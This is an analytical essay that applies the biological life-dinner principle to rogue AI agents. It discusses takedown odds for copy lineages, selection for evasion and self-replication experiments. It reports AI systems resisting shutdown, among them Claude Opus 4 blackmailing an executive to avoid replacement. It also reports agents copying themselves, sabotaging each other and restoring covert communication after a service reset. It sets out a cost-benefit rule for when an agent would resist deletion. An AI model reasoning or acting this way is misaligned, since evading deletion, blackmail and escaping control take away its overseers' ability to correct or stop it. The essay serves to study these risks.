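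In this model, having more to lose affects what the animals choose to do, not how fast they evolve. The prey accepts a danger that isn't worth it to the predator, so the predator gives up. An observer would record a failed hunt, even though the predator would have done worse by carrying on. Many low success rates could therefore be consistent with equal selection on both sides, or even with stronger selection on predators.

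It is uncertain how often this happens in nature. Humphreys and Ruxton's model is theoretical, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a predator was unwilling or unable to continue. One test would be to make the ground less secure and see whether predators break off more attacks. Mukherjee and Heithaus (2013), in *Dangerous prey and daring predators*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to the risks that dangerous prey pose to their predators. Humphreys and Ruxton's model also cannot explain low success rates in predators that have no chase to abandon, such as pitcher plants.

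### Improvements that get no response

The arms-race comparison may be misleading. It assumes that when one side improves, the other comes under more pressure to improve too. Abrams objected in 1986 that mathematical models do not support this as a general rule, and that the escape of prey does not prove that predators have failed to adapt.

A simple example shows why predators might not respond to better defences in their prey. Suppose that a predator catches 20 prey a year, and that running faster would increase its catch by 10 percent, or two prey. If the prey then evolve better defences and the catch falls to 10, the same increase in speed adds only one. If the extra speed takes as many resources as before, it is less worthwhile for the predator. Prey, however, benefit more from a defence when predators improve. If predators become twice as good at catching them, a defence that prevents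 a tenth of deaths from predation saves twice as many lives.

Hunger could reverse this result for predators, since an extra meal is worth more to an animal that is close to starving. So whether predators respond to better defences depends partly on how hungry those defences make them and partly on what they would have to give up to respond.

The Californian newts may be a real example of prey failing to respond to a predator's improvement. Once the local snakes could eat any newt without harm, a little more toxin would no longer save a newt. Selection for more toxin as a defence against snakes would then have stopped, just when the newts were furthest behind. McLean and colleagues found the same effect in their second model, where selection weakens on both sides when one side becomes much faster than the other.

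That model also suggests why predators might escape an arms race more easily than prey. When prey greatly outnumber predators, the predators can evolve until nearly every attack succeeds, because each prey animal seldom meets a predator and so is under weak selection to improve its defenses. McLean and colleagues never found the opposite result, in which nearly every attack fails, because predators that catch almost nothing are under strong selection to improve. Newts and snakes show the same pattern, but hunger probably doesn't explain it, since the snakes rarely eat newts.

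Studies of food webs, the networks of which species eat which, also count against a general advantage for prey. McLean and colleagues cite three, published between 2006 and 2016, as evidence that the traits animals use to find and catch food typically evolve much faster than the traits that make them vulnerable to predators. One sign of this would be closely related species that share predators but eat different things.

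This evidence covers many more species than the case studies do, but it is less direct. A species that switches to a new food, perhaps to avoid competing with its relatives, changes how it feeds without necessarily getting better at catching its old prey. A prey species' defences might also change slowly if it has several kinds of predator, because a change that protects it from one could expose it to another. Faster evolution in feeding traits therefore contradicts the claim that prey generally evolve faster, but it does not show that predators are winning any particular race.

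### When does having more to lose matter?

A defender of the life-dinner principle could reply that it was only meant to hold if all else is equal. This is a fair reading of Dawkins and Krebs's cautious wording, and McLean and colleagues read them similarly. Both of their models also support a limited version of the principle, in which predators that cope better with missed meals are generally under weaker selection.

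The reply keeps the principle true but makes it much less useful for prediction, because all else is not equal in any of these cases. Zebras have to maintain muscle they rarely use, newts are poisonous, and most of a cuckoo's potential hosts never meet one. Someone who knew only which side had more to lose would expect zebras to be at least as athletic as lions, and newts to escape from snakes more often than snakes escape from newts.

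Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer proposed a better guide in 2009, as Humphreys and Ruxton report. They argued that which side is under stronger selection depends on what share of the prey's deaths the predator causes and how important that prey is in the predator's diet. Selection should be stronger on the prey when one predator causes most of their deaths but can easily eat something else. It should be stronger on the predator when it depends on a prey species that mostly dies of other causes. McLean and colleagues' formulas lead to a similar condition, which compares the share of prey killed by predators with the share of predators that starve.

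Newts and garter snakes are a difficult case even for this improved rule. Newts are a small part of the snakes' diet, and the Brodies found no other predator that could survive eating a rough-skinned newt. If snakes cause a large share of adult newts' deaths, the rule predicts that the newts should be ahead. The snakes' lead must then come from something the rule leaves out, such as the danger of eating a newt or the large effect of a single mutation. If most newts die of disease, drought or other causes, the newts may have been under little selection to keep up.

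A clearer test would compare two equally common, equally harmless prey species hunted by the same predator, which depends on one for food but can easily do without the other. If having more to lose matters in the way Dawkins and Krebs proposed, the predator should be further behind in the arms race with the prey it can do without.

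## Who is running for its life when defenders hunt rogue AI?

The life-dinner principle applies when one side risks its life and the other risks only a meal, and a rogue AI agent could be on either side. It resembles prey when a takedown team tries to delete it, a parasite when it runs on somebody else's machine, and a predator when it attacks people or institutions. These analogies come from biology, and nobody appears to have tested them.

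| Rogue's role | Opponent | What the rogue loses if it fails | What the opponent loses if it fails | Side the principle favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Takedown team | The running copy and anything it had not saved | Some hours of work | Rogue |
| Parasite | Compromised machine and its owner | Its place on that machine | Computing power, and sometimes data or service | Usually the rogue |
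| Predator | Person or institution | One chance to get money or access | Savings, essential services or even lives | Person or institution |

The same agent could play all three roles in a day, so the principle makes no single prediction about rogue AI.

### Prey, parasite or predator

Takedown is the closest match to the fable. A deleted copy has no second chance, while a team that misses a copy can search again the next day. But a predator hunts to eat, whereas a takedown team hunts to prevent harm that may fall on somebody else. A cloud company that overlooks a rogue copy on one of its servers might lose a little electricity while the copy robs a bank's customers. The team could therefore lose less from a failed hunt than a predator loses from a missed dinner, even if the total loss is very large.

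The parasite comparison suits an agent that runs on hardware it has taken over. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for cryptomining, which uses computing power to earn cryptocurrency. Whoever controls such an agent, the machine's owner mostly loses electricity and speed. If the owner finds and removes the agent, it loses that machine completely.

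Flegr, in *Evolutionary parasitology*, gives three reasons why parasites usually stay ahead of their hosts in the arms race. The first is that parasites have more to lose. The second is that they produce far more offspring. A single *Taenia saginata* tapeworm can lay about 720,000 eggs a day, and so few of the offspring survive that selection among them is strong. The third reason, which Flegr considers probably the most important, is that all of a parasite's ancestors met a host, whereas only some hosts in each generation meet the parasite.

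The argument about offspring is weaker for AI agents. A copy that runs its own model needs a machine powerful enough to run it, and a copy that uses a hijacked model stops working when the owner locks it out. The argument about ancestors applies better. Every copy in a rogue lineage would descend from copies that stayed on a machine long enough to multiply, while most machines would never have hosted one. But this argument is the rare-enemy principle applied to hosts. As with cuckoos, numbers and stakes both favour the parasite, so if a rogue stayed ahead of the machines it infects, that would not show that it did so because it had more to lose.

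Some hosts do die, losing as much as any parasite could. Flegr (2009), in *Application of the “life-dinner” principle largely predetermines the outcome*, argues that this hardly affects the outcome of the arms race, because a parasite usually does better if its host survives. A rogue agent might likewise do better by leaving a server in working order, since a crash would make the owner investigate. However, in the chapter on parasitology, Flegr calls the idea that parasites always become milder largely incorrect and says that harm can rise or fall, depending on what spreads the parasite to the most new hosts.

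Parasites tend to do more harm when their hosts are short-lived or when several strains compete inside the same host. The same is true of parasites that, like anthrax, leave durable spores that can infect a new host after the old one dies. An agent with copies stored elsewhere has something like spores. It could wreck the machine it was running on and restart from a copy, so the machine's owner might well have more at stake than the agent.

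The stakes are most clearly reversed when a rogue attacks an institution. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) lists electrical grids, water and transport systems and financial institutions as possible targets. An agent that fails to extort money from one hospital can try another, but the hospital may have to turn patients away if the agent gets in. The hospital is now in the rabbit's position, so the principle predicts that it should stay ahead of the agent.

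The sceptics in Ortutay's article object that the agents that companies have called rogue were working towards goals humans had set. Who set the goals affects how likely an agent is to attack a hospital, but makes little difference to what the hospital would lose in an attack.

A rogue AI in the predator's role could also starve by running out of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that would pay for their own operation. Such an agent can keep going only if its revenue covers its model calls, software tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. With savings, it could fail many times before it had to stop, as a fox with plenty of fat can survive missed meals. If it spent each payment as soon as it arrived, a few failures could force it to stop.

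### What counts as death?

Deleting a copy ends that copy, but the rogue may be more than one copy. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI, discusses a similar puzzle about an aspen clone in Utah, which has around 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. If you cut down one tree, the others stay standing, so each tree is in some sense an individual. But the whole clone is also in some sense one organism, and for that organism, losing a tree is more like losing a branch.

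With AI agents, even more things could count as the individual. *Persona self replication experiment* lists the running instance, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the persona, the lineage and the whole system of software around the model. It also reports moving a persona to other models with "decent fidelity" by training those models further. If a persona can move like this, it could survive even if defenders deleted every copy of the original weights.

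The life-dinner principle is most usefully applied to the copy and the lineage. Defenders delete individual copies, but the lineage outlasts them. Qu and colleagues argue that once an agent can start new copies on new machines, persistence becomes a property of the lineage. The lineage can then survive as long as it starts working copies faster than defenders take them down.

Suppose a lineage has 20 copies and defenders have a 90 percent chance of removing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. On average, two copies survive. If two survive and the number of copies then doubles every day, the lineage is back to 20 in a little over three days.

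The takedown killed the 18 deleted copies, but it was closer to a missed meal for the lineage. Takedowns, like missed meals, do more harm when they come close together. If the defenders could immediately try again, with the same independent 90 percent chance of deleting each remaining copy, their overall chance of removing all 20 would rise from 12 percent to 82 percent.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes accepted the loss of one run to benefit others. Most were instances of the same model, but they were not a rogue lineage, since OpenAI had launched all of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents often risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. Axios'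 *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that concluded, "Sacrifice rational," and reports that a peer asked another agent to accept "permadeath".

These agents may have had little left to lose. Coordinators recruited agents that were running out of budget, and some volunteers had already seen a forbidden answer and expected to fail anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, another agent abandoned a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its result outweighed the benefit to the others. The volunteers mainly risked failing a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a rogue copy would respond to deletion.

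### When one weakness can kill every copy

The 12 percent figure assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others, which is unlikely for copies of the same program. They may share recognisable code, a stolen password or a payment account. Suppose a single measure has a 90 percent chance of stopping every copy and otherwise stops none. The chance of losing all 20 is then 90 percent, and it would be the same with a thousand copies. Extra copies no longer protect the lineage, so it is running for its life just as a single copy would be.

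Even a small chance of a shared weakness limits how much extra copies help. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that defenders find such a weakness and use it to remove every copy, and that otherwise the copies' fates are independent as before. The chance of losing all 20 is then about 39 percent. More copies would reduce this, but never below 30 percent.

A shared wallet is one possible weakness common to all the copies. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer with access to it can hinder every copy by withdrawing the funds. Giving each copy its own wallet removes that weakness, but Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that share money with the developer to appear first, because the developer can profit from them.

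The Hugging Face attack shows how many agents can be stopped at once when they depend on the same infrastructure. Early on 12 July 2026, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. The agents had separate tasks and sandboxes, but they all depended on OpenAI's infrastructure.

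An escaped population might not have such an obvious point of failure. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that there would be "no single off switch" once copies had spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a shutdown across all of them, and that copies an organisation thought it had decommissioned might keep running. But these arguments are about who controls the machines, and spreading to machines with different owners does not remove a flaw that every copy carries. If one owner finds a reliable way to detect the agent, the others can use it too, although some may be slow to do so.

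A weakness shared by every copy puts the whole lineage at risk, but it doesn't necessarily make the lineage adapt faster. Suppose that 20 copies differ in how well they hide and defenders remove 18. The two survivors are probably better at hiding than average, and new copies can inherit whatever helped them hide. If defenders instead remove all 20 through a shared flaw, no copy is left to pass on an improvement. Selection can then act only between lineages, if there are any others.

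So the partial takedown that a lineage survives most easily may also improve it the most. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this effect to antimicrobial treatment, which can clear susceptible microbes while resistant ones survive and cause later infections.

### How hunting creates pressure to hide

The prey half of McLean and colleagues' model can be translated for a single rogue copy. Let *h* be the number of takedown attempts each copy faces per day, and *p* the share of attempts that succeed. Copies also stop for other reasons, such as reboots, unpaid bills and failed hardware, at a daily rate *m*. A copy then runs for 1/(m + p h) days on average. Selection for evasion is the proportional gain in this lifespan from a small reduction in *p*:

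selection for evasion = h / (m + p h)

This is the formula for selection on prey with the top and bottom divided by the number of prey, so *h* replaces the rate of attacks on each animal. The figures below use illustrative values of *m* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, because nobody has measured these rates for rogue agents.

| Takedown attempts per copy per day | Average life of a copy | Share of losses from takedowns | Selection for evasion |
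|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 days | 5% | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 8 days | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 days | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 days | 83% | 1.67 |

When a copy faces one attempt every 100 days, lowering *p* by one percentage point lengthens its life by about 0.1 percent. When it faces one every five days, the same improvement lengthens its life by about 1 percent. Selection for evasion is more than ten times as strong in the second case, even though the copy has just as much to lose in each attempt.

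A rarely hunted copy would benefit much more from cutting its other losses than from cutting *p*. At *h* = 0.01, cutting all other losses by a tenth would lengthen its life by about 10 percent, while cutting *p* by a tenth would lengthen it by only 0.5 percent. At *h* = 0.2, either change would add about 5 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that evade detection better, resist interference or earn money more efficiently will replace less capable ones. The formula suggests that this depends on what is ending the copies, because copies that nobody is hunting gain nothing from being harder to catch.

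Hunting may create pressure to hide, but it can also wipe out the lineage before hiding evolves. Flegr measures a parasite line's success by R0, the average number of hosts that each infected host infects when no host has met the parasite before. A rough equivalent for a rogue is the average number of new copies that each copy starts in its lifetime. Suppose a copy starts 0.15 new copies a day. At *h* = 0.01, it starts about 1.4 in its lifetime, so the lineage grows. At *h* = 0.2, it starts only 0.75, so the lineage shrinks. For the lineage to grow again under the heavier hunting, *p* would have to fall below 0.25 before the last copy disappeared.

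A growing lineage could also outgrow the defenders' capacity to hunt it. If defenders can make 20 attempts a day and there are 100 copies, *h* is 0.2. If the lineage grows to 2,000 copies and the defenders' capacity stays the same, *h* falls to 0.01, and selection for evasion falls from 1.0 to 0.095. This is the rare-enemy principle applied to the rogue's side of the race. Each copy is safer because there are more of them, so there is less selection for copies that are harder to catch. Automated defenders might avoid this by making more attempts as the copies multiply.

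Selection for evasion can increase even if defenders do nothing new. If copies got better at paying their bills and *m* fell from 0.1 to 0.02, selection at *h* = 0.01 would rise from 0.095 to 0.4, because takedowns would cause a larger share of the remaining losses.

### Defenders do not evolve by starving

The predator half of the model does not apply to defenders. In the model, predators improve because poor hunters starve sooner and good hunters leave more offspring. A takedown team that misses a rogue copy does not starve, and its employer might even give it more staff. The team has no equivalent of *b*, a predator's sensitivity to missed meals. We therefore have no figure for selection on defenders to compare with the 1.0 for a heavily hunted copy, and cannot use McLean and colleagues' inequality to determine which side is under more pressure.

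Defenders change by making decisions, which can be much faster than evolution. According to Wijk and colleagues, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal service on 4 July 2026, and a security investigation began the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the service, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there for each other. OpenAI had changed its defence within two days, and no company had to fail first. But it approved the restart of experiments on 7 July, and by the next day some of the new agents had found ways to communicate through the service again.

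Unlike natural selection, a decision depends on somebody understanding the problem. Rabbits can get faster over generations without knowing anything about foxes, but a defender who misidentifies an attacker may strengthen the wrong defence. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on a response. One of the main needs that emerged was working out who was responsible for the attack.

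Defenders can also learn from attacks on others. A firm can patch a flaw after seeing a careless firm attacked through it, whereas a rabbit cannot inherit speed from an unrelated rabbit that escaped. After the investigations into the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that more than 100 companies had signed a letter warning of more widespread AI-powered cyberattacks. Most of them had not been targets of that attack, although signing a letter takes much less effort than securing a network.

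The rare-enemy principle could still apply to defenders by limiting the attention and budgets they give to rogue AI. If a rogue agent attacked one firm in 10,000 each year, the other 9,999 would have no experience of their own to learn from and plenty of other problems to deal with. Full escape is still hypothetical, as Sourbut notes, so almost no defender has had to remove a self-sustaining rogue agent.

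Some defences against rogues don't depend on meeting one, though. A rogue agent would probably break into systems through many of the same weaknesses that criminals use, so a firm that fixes them to keep criminals out also protects itself against rogues. The rare-enemy principle matters more for specialised defences, such as searching for hidden model files or investigating unexplained use of AI hardware.

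Hosts can lose specialised defences when a parasite becomes rare. Flegr explains that resistance usually takes resources away from growth or reproduction, so less resistant hosts then gradually take over, which makes it easier for the parasite to return. A firm could repeat this cycle by choosing to stop paying for specialised monitoring after a few quiet years.

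## Does the threat of deletion put real pressure on AI agents?

The threat of deletion could change rogue agents through selection or foresight. Selection changes a population when defenders delete the copies that are easiest to find and the remaining copies pass on whatever made them harder to find. An individual agent uses foresight when it reasons that somebody may delete it and tries to prevent that.

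The evidence is stronger for foresight than for selection. Some models resist a shutdown more when researchers tell them it is permanent. Researchers have also got AI agents to copy themselves, and in one experiment later copies did better than earlier ones, but nobody has shown copies getting better at surviving because defenders deleted the others.

### Foresight needs no deaths

Rabbits run from foxes because foxes ate many of the rabbits that didn't. An AI agent could respond to a threat that nobody has ever carried out. If it reads an email about engineers' plans to switch it off on Friday, it could use what it learned about shutdown in training to act before then.

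The agent can have a reason to avoid deletion without fearing death. Suppose its task is to write 100 reports, and it has written 50 when it reads the email. If nobody else will write the other 50, the agent has a reason to keep running even if it cares only about reports. AI researchers call this an instrumental goal, because running is a means to something else.

We can write down when resistance would make sense to such an agent. Let *V* be what the agent loses if somebody deletes it, *d* the amount by which resisting lowers its chance of deletion, and *C* what it gives up by resisting. It should resist if:

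d × V > C

Suppose hiding lowers the chance of deletion from 60 percent to 40 percent. With 50 reports at stake, hiding saves ten reports on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than writing ten reports. If another copy would finish the reports anyway, *V* is zero and the agent has no reason to hide. If hiding would make defenders suspicious, *d* could be negative, in which case the agent would do better to carry on as normal.

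In this calculation, the more an agent has to lose, the more reason it has to resist, as with prey on the risky path in Humphreys and Ruxton's model. The rare-enemy principle applies less here, because an agent can prepare for a threat it expects to meet only once. The fable about running for your life may therefore fit a planning agent better than it fits a rabbit.

How much an agent has to lose from deletion depends on its goals, which come mostly from training. Developers can try to train a model to accept being shut down, whereas natural selection would not normally favour a rabbit that let foxes eat it. The threat of deletion could therefore affect two AI models very differently.

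### Why identical copies give selection little to work on

Suppose a lineage has 100 identical copies, and a search by defenders has an 85 percent chance of removing each one. About 15 survive, but only by luck. Once they have multiplied back to 100, the next search will again remove about 85.

Now suppose that half of the copies have a 90 percent chance of removal and half have an 80 percent chance, and that new copies inherit their parent's chance. The search still leaves about 15 copies, but ten of them are the kind that is harder to find. When the lineage has grown back to 100, the average chance of removal is 83 percent. After three searches it is 81 percent. It can't fall below 80 percent unless some copy finds a better way to hide, because selection can only spread traits that some copies already have.

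Copies with the same weights can still behave differently because language models usually generate text partly at random, so one copy might do something conspicuous while another doesn't. But a new copy does not inherit the random choices that kept its parent from being noticed, just as young rabbits do not inherit speed that their parents gained from better food.

Location is a harder case. If defenders check company servers every day but never old television boxes, most of the surviving copies will be on television boxes. Those copies might then start new ones on similar devices nearby. The lineage would become harder to remove even though no copy had become better at hiding, and an observer could easily mistake this for adaptation.

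A copy could pass on a real improvement to its descendants through its weights, its instructions or its notes. Improving the weights means training the model further, which usually takes much more memory and computing power than running it. A copy could also pass on weights compressed to fit on a smaller machine, but compression tends to make a model slightly worse. Instructions and notes are only text, so an agent can rewrite them in seconds.

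Text can evolve even while a model's weights stay fixed. Researchers have joined pieces of text together, given them to language models, and treated each answer as a new piece. In a very small "primordial soup" made this way, pieces of text that copied themselves emerged with three different models. They were not agents, and nobody was looking for them, but they gave selection something to act on without any change to the models.

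### Spreading across cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested several abilities that a rogue lineage would need to live on household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, they concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

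The researchers tested whether such hardware could run a useful model at all by splitting a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, or weights, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the whole model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, a 500-token plan would take about 21 minutes to write.

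A copy spread over 15 boxes, with no spares, also fails if any one of them goes offline. If each box has a 1 percent chance per day that somebody will unplug it, the copy has a 14 percent chance of failing on a given day. By the formula for pressure on copies, such losses weaken selection for evading defenders. A lineage on television boxes might gain more from coping with owners who switch them off than from evasion.

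In another test, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted an AI worm, a program that uses AI to copy itself between machines, on one of them and instructed the worm to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle.

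Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order, as you would expect if they had a modest error rate at each step. If copying takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes all ten only 35 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it would succeed 82 percent of the time. A small model might go from usually failing to usually succeeding with only a small improvement at each step. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

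The model that ran on the television boxes did not spread. GLM-5.2 did, but The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The machines also required no login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the success rate as an upper bound on real-world success. They wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

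Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, went further and said that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the worm did not start by itself but relied on the researchers' code to run it, that it had orders to copy itself, and that the researchers had left the machines open on purpose. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections.

GLM-5.2 copied itself because its instructions told it to, which matters a great deal for whether deletion puts pressure on agents. The study gives no reason to think that it would have copied itself to avoid deletion, and has no control condition in which the same agent faced a threat but had no orders to spread. The orders matter less for whether such a worm could exist, since a criminal could give the same ones. The open machines are a more serious objection to the claim that it could.

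Saxton's test suggests that a lineage that moves to cheaper hardware might fit on more machines but may also make more mistakes. He put a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that helps run his house. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second and passed six of his eight checks. In one of the failures, it issued a command for a garage light when it had permission to control only three other devices. A version with 4 billion parameters might have done better, but it would not fit alongside the computer's normal work.

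### How fast would a lineage grow?

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm built on small models would take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one copy could become about 1,000 in a month. Defenders would need to remove about 21 percent of the copies each day to keep the number constant, compared with 50 percent if the worm doubled daily.

Slow growth also gives selection fewer chances to act. A lineage that doubles every three days doubles only about ten times in a month. OpenAI changed its defence against its own misbehaving agents within two days, less time than such a lineage would take to double once. But defenders might not use this advantage. Zhou and Freeman point out that nobody could switch off such a worm from one central point, and that most people do not inspect their television boxes for intruders.

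An agent with foresight could change its plan faster than these rounds of selection, in the time it takes to write a few hundred tokens. Even at the speed of the television boxes, that would take minutes rather than weeks.

### What later copies can learn from earlier ones

Anthropic's study found that small models could pass on improvements by leaving notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones.

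This is much too large and fast to result from selection on small differences between copies. Suppose their notes gave half of the first copies a 40 percent chance of success and the other half a 50 percent chance. If each copy made one attempt and passed its notes on unchanged, the average chance of success in the next generation would be 45.6 percent, up from 45 percent. Selection alone could never raise the average above 50 percent.

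Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, to separate these two kinds of change. In words:

change in the average trait = change from unequal reproduction + change between parents and offspring

Selection is the part that comes from unequal reproduction. The other part is usually small for rabbit speed, since a rabbit that learns a better escape route cannot write it down for its young. Notes make this part large for AI agents, because a copy can improve the notes it inherited and pass on the better version. The agents can therefore change even if every copy leaves the same number of descendants.

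The notes worked without anyone deleting copies. Deletion might even have slowed the improvement, because a copy passes on nothing if defenders delete it before it saves its notes. Frequent takedowns would then increase selection for evasion, as in the formula, but leave each copy less time to learn.

Notes also may not help agents with hiding as much as they helped with setting up a model. An agent setting up a model soon finds out whether it works and can record what went wrong, but an agent that fails to hide may be deleted before it can record anything. A surviving copy could notice that another copy had gone silent, but it might not know whether defenders had found that copy or the owner had replaced the device it ran on. It could easily record the wrong lesson, and its descendants might then avoid something harmless while repeating the real mistake.

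Defenders could also use the notes. If copies keep them in a shared location, a defender who finds one copy can learn what the others know. A lineage that shares notes widely might learn faster but be easier to remove all at once.

### Better models are not better descendants

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested copying on more powerful hardware. In its experiments of May 2026, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the agent's software and instructions. The researchers said this was probably the first time anyone had shown an AI model exploiting vulnerabilities to copy itself onto a new server (Euronews, 2026).

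Frontier models' success rate at self-replication rose from 6 percent to 81 percent in twelve months, according to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*. The gains came from companies training and releasing better models. No copy in the experiment became more capable because its ancestors had survived, so the rise is not an example of a lineage adapting.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which describes the experiments, gives the 81 percent as the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded at the same task in 33 percent of attempts. When Qwen models tried to copy themselves, the larger one succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts and a smaller one in 33 percent.

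When Claude installs Qwen, the new copy inherits Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's. It is only as likely as any other Qwen model to make another copy, so a lineage that starts with an 81 percent success rate drops to Qwen's lower rate in the next generation. In the breeder's equation, the heritability of Claude's skill is zero.

Copies could still spread at the lower rates if they made enough attempts. A Qwen model that succeeds 33 percent of the time needs about three attempts, on average, to replace itself, and one that succeeds 6 percent of the time needs about 17. Palisade found that a successful copy could attack a new target and make further copies. But each new copy received the same instructions as its parent, which left little variation for selection to act on, and Palisade did not report later copies becoming more successful.

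As in Anthropic's study, the copying was not spontaneous. Live in the Future notes that the agents were explicitly told to replicate and that the testing software approved their commands without human review. The tests did not compare agents that faced deletion with agents that didn't, so the 81 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of a threat.

Security experts doubted that the copying would work as well on a properly defended network. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected even a medium level of monitoring to make the results look far less frightening. But Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

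Size is one reason for doubt, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, according to experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Small models would be less conspicuous. The one on Saxton's household computer is only 768 MB, but it made mistakes that a larger model might have avoided. If defenders looked mainly for large transfers, selection would favour small copies, and the lineage might become less capable as it became harder to notice. Prey face a similar trade-off when they grow better defences at the expense of their ability to compete for food.

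### A worm that adapts to each machine

A study published in June 2026 described a worm that ran open-weight language models on the machines it took over. The worm devised a different attack for each target on a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call".

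The AI worm matters here because it doesn't need selection to adapt. An ordinary worm relies on vulnerabilities that its author chose in advance, so computer owners can stop it by fixing them. A better attack would have to come from the author or from a lucky mutation, and would then spread as less successful worms died out. If the AI worm meets a machine with those vulnerabilities fixed, a single copy can look for others and work out a better attack within its lifetime.

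Adapting to each target is different from getting better over generations, because every new copy might have to solve the same problem again. The study's summary describes copies that respond to what they find, but reports no increase in success from earlier copies to later ones. Of the three replication studies, only Anthropic's clearly reported inherited improvement.

The researchers also built the worm to spread, so its spread is not evidence of a drive to survive. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a higher or lower threat of removal to see whether that changes how carefully the worm hides.

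### What agents do when somebody threatens them

Experiments on foresight need to give an agent a reason to avoid deletion and test whether it does more than an agent without that reason. These replication studies did not do this. Many of the best-known results don't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the instructions.

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. Some of these used models with as few as 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer. The researchers prompted the systems to replicate themselves to avoid being killed, so even a system that ignored the threat had an order to follow. The result is good evidence of ability but weak evidence that the threat had any effect, because there is no comparable figure for a prompt that gave the same order without mentioning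 killing.

The software around the models also helped them copy themselves. In earlier experiments, the Fudan researchers prompted models to think several steps ahead and to reflect in detail on the results of each action. One openly available model then copied itself in five out of ten trials, and another did so in nine. Without this help, a model might have been just as likely to try to copy itself but less likely to succeed.

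The Fudan researchers did describe some cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions, or planned how to survive a shutdown command. These cases are closer to foresight. But without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the systems were trying to survive or had concluded from the situation that the researchers wanted them to copy themselves.

The same problem affects any scenario built around a threat. The February 2026 edition of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management report included a termination-threat scenario. An agent that makes extra copies of itself under such a threat may be trying to survive, or it may think its job needs them. To measure the effect of the threat, researchers would have to compare the agent's behaviour with and without it.

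Agents may also harm each other without any wish to survive. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers gave agents conflicting tasks and the agents escalated to sabotage. An agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to interfere with another agent that keeps undoing its work. This sabotage resembles an arms race, but it would happen even if both agents were certain to survive. To attribute any of it to the threat of deletion, researchers would have to keep the conflict the same and vary only what happens to the loser.

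### Does a greater threat produce more resistance?

Anthropic made a better comparison in June 2025, when it tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Without being told to use this information, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs in which it faced replacement and its goal conflicted with the company's. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the models almost never behaved harmfully. Some models resorted to blackmail even when they faced replacement but their goals did not conflict with the company's.

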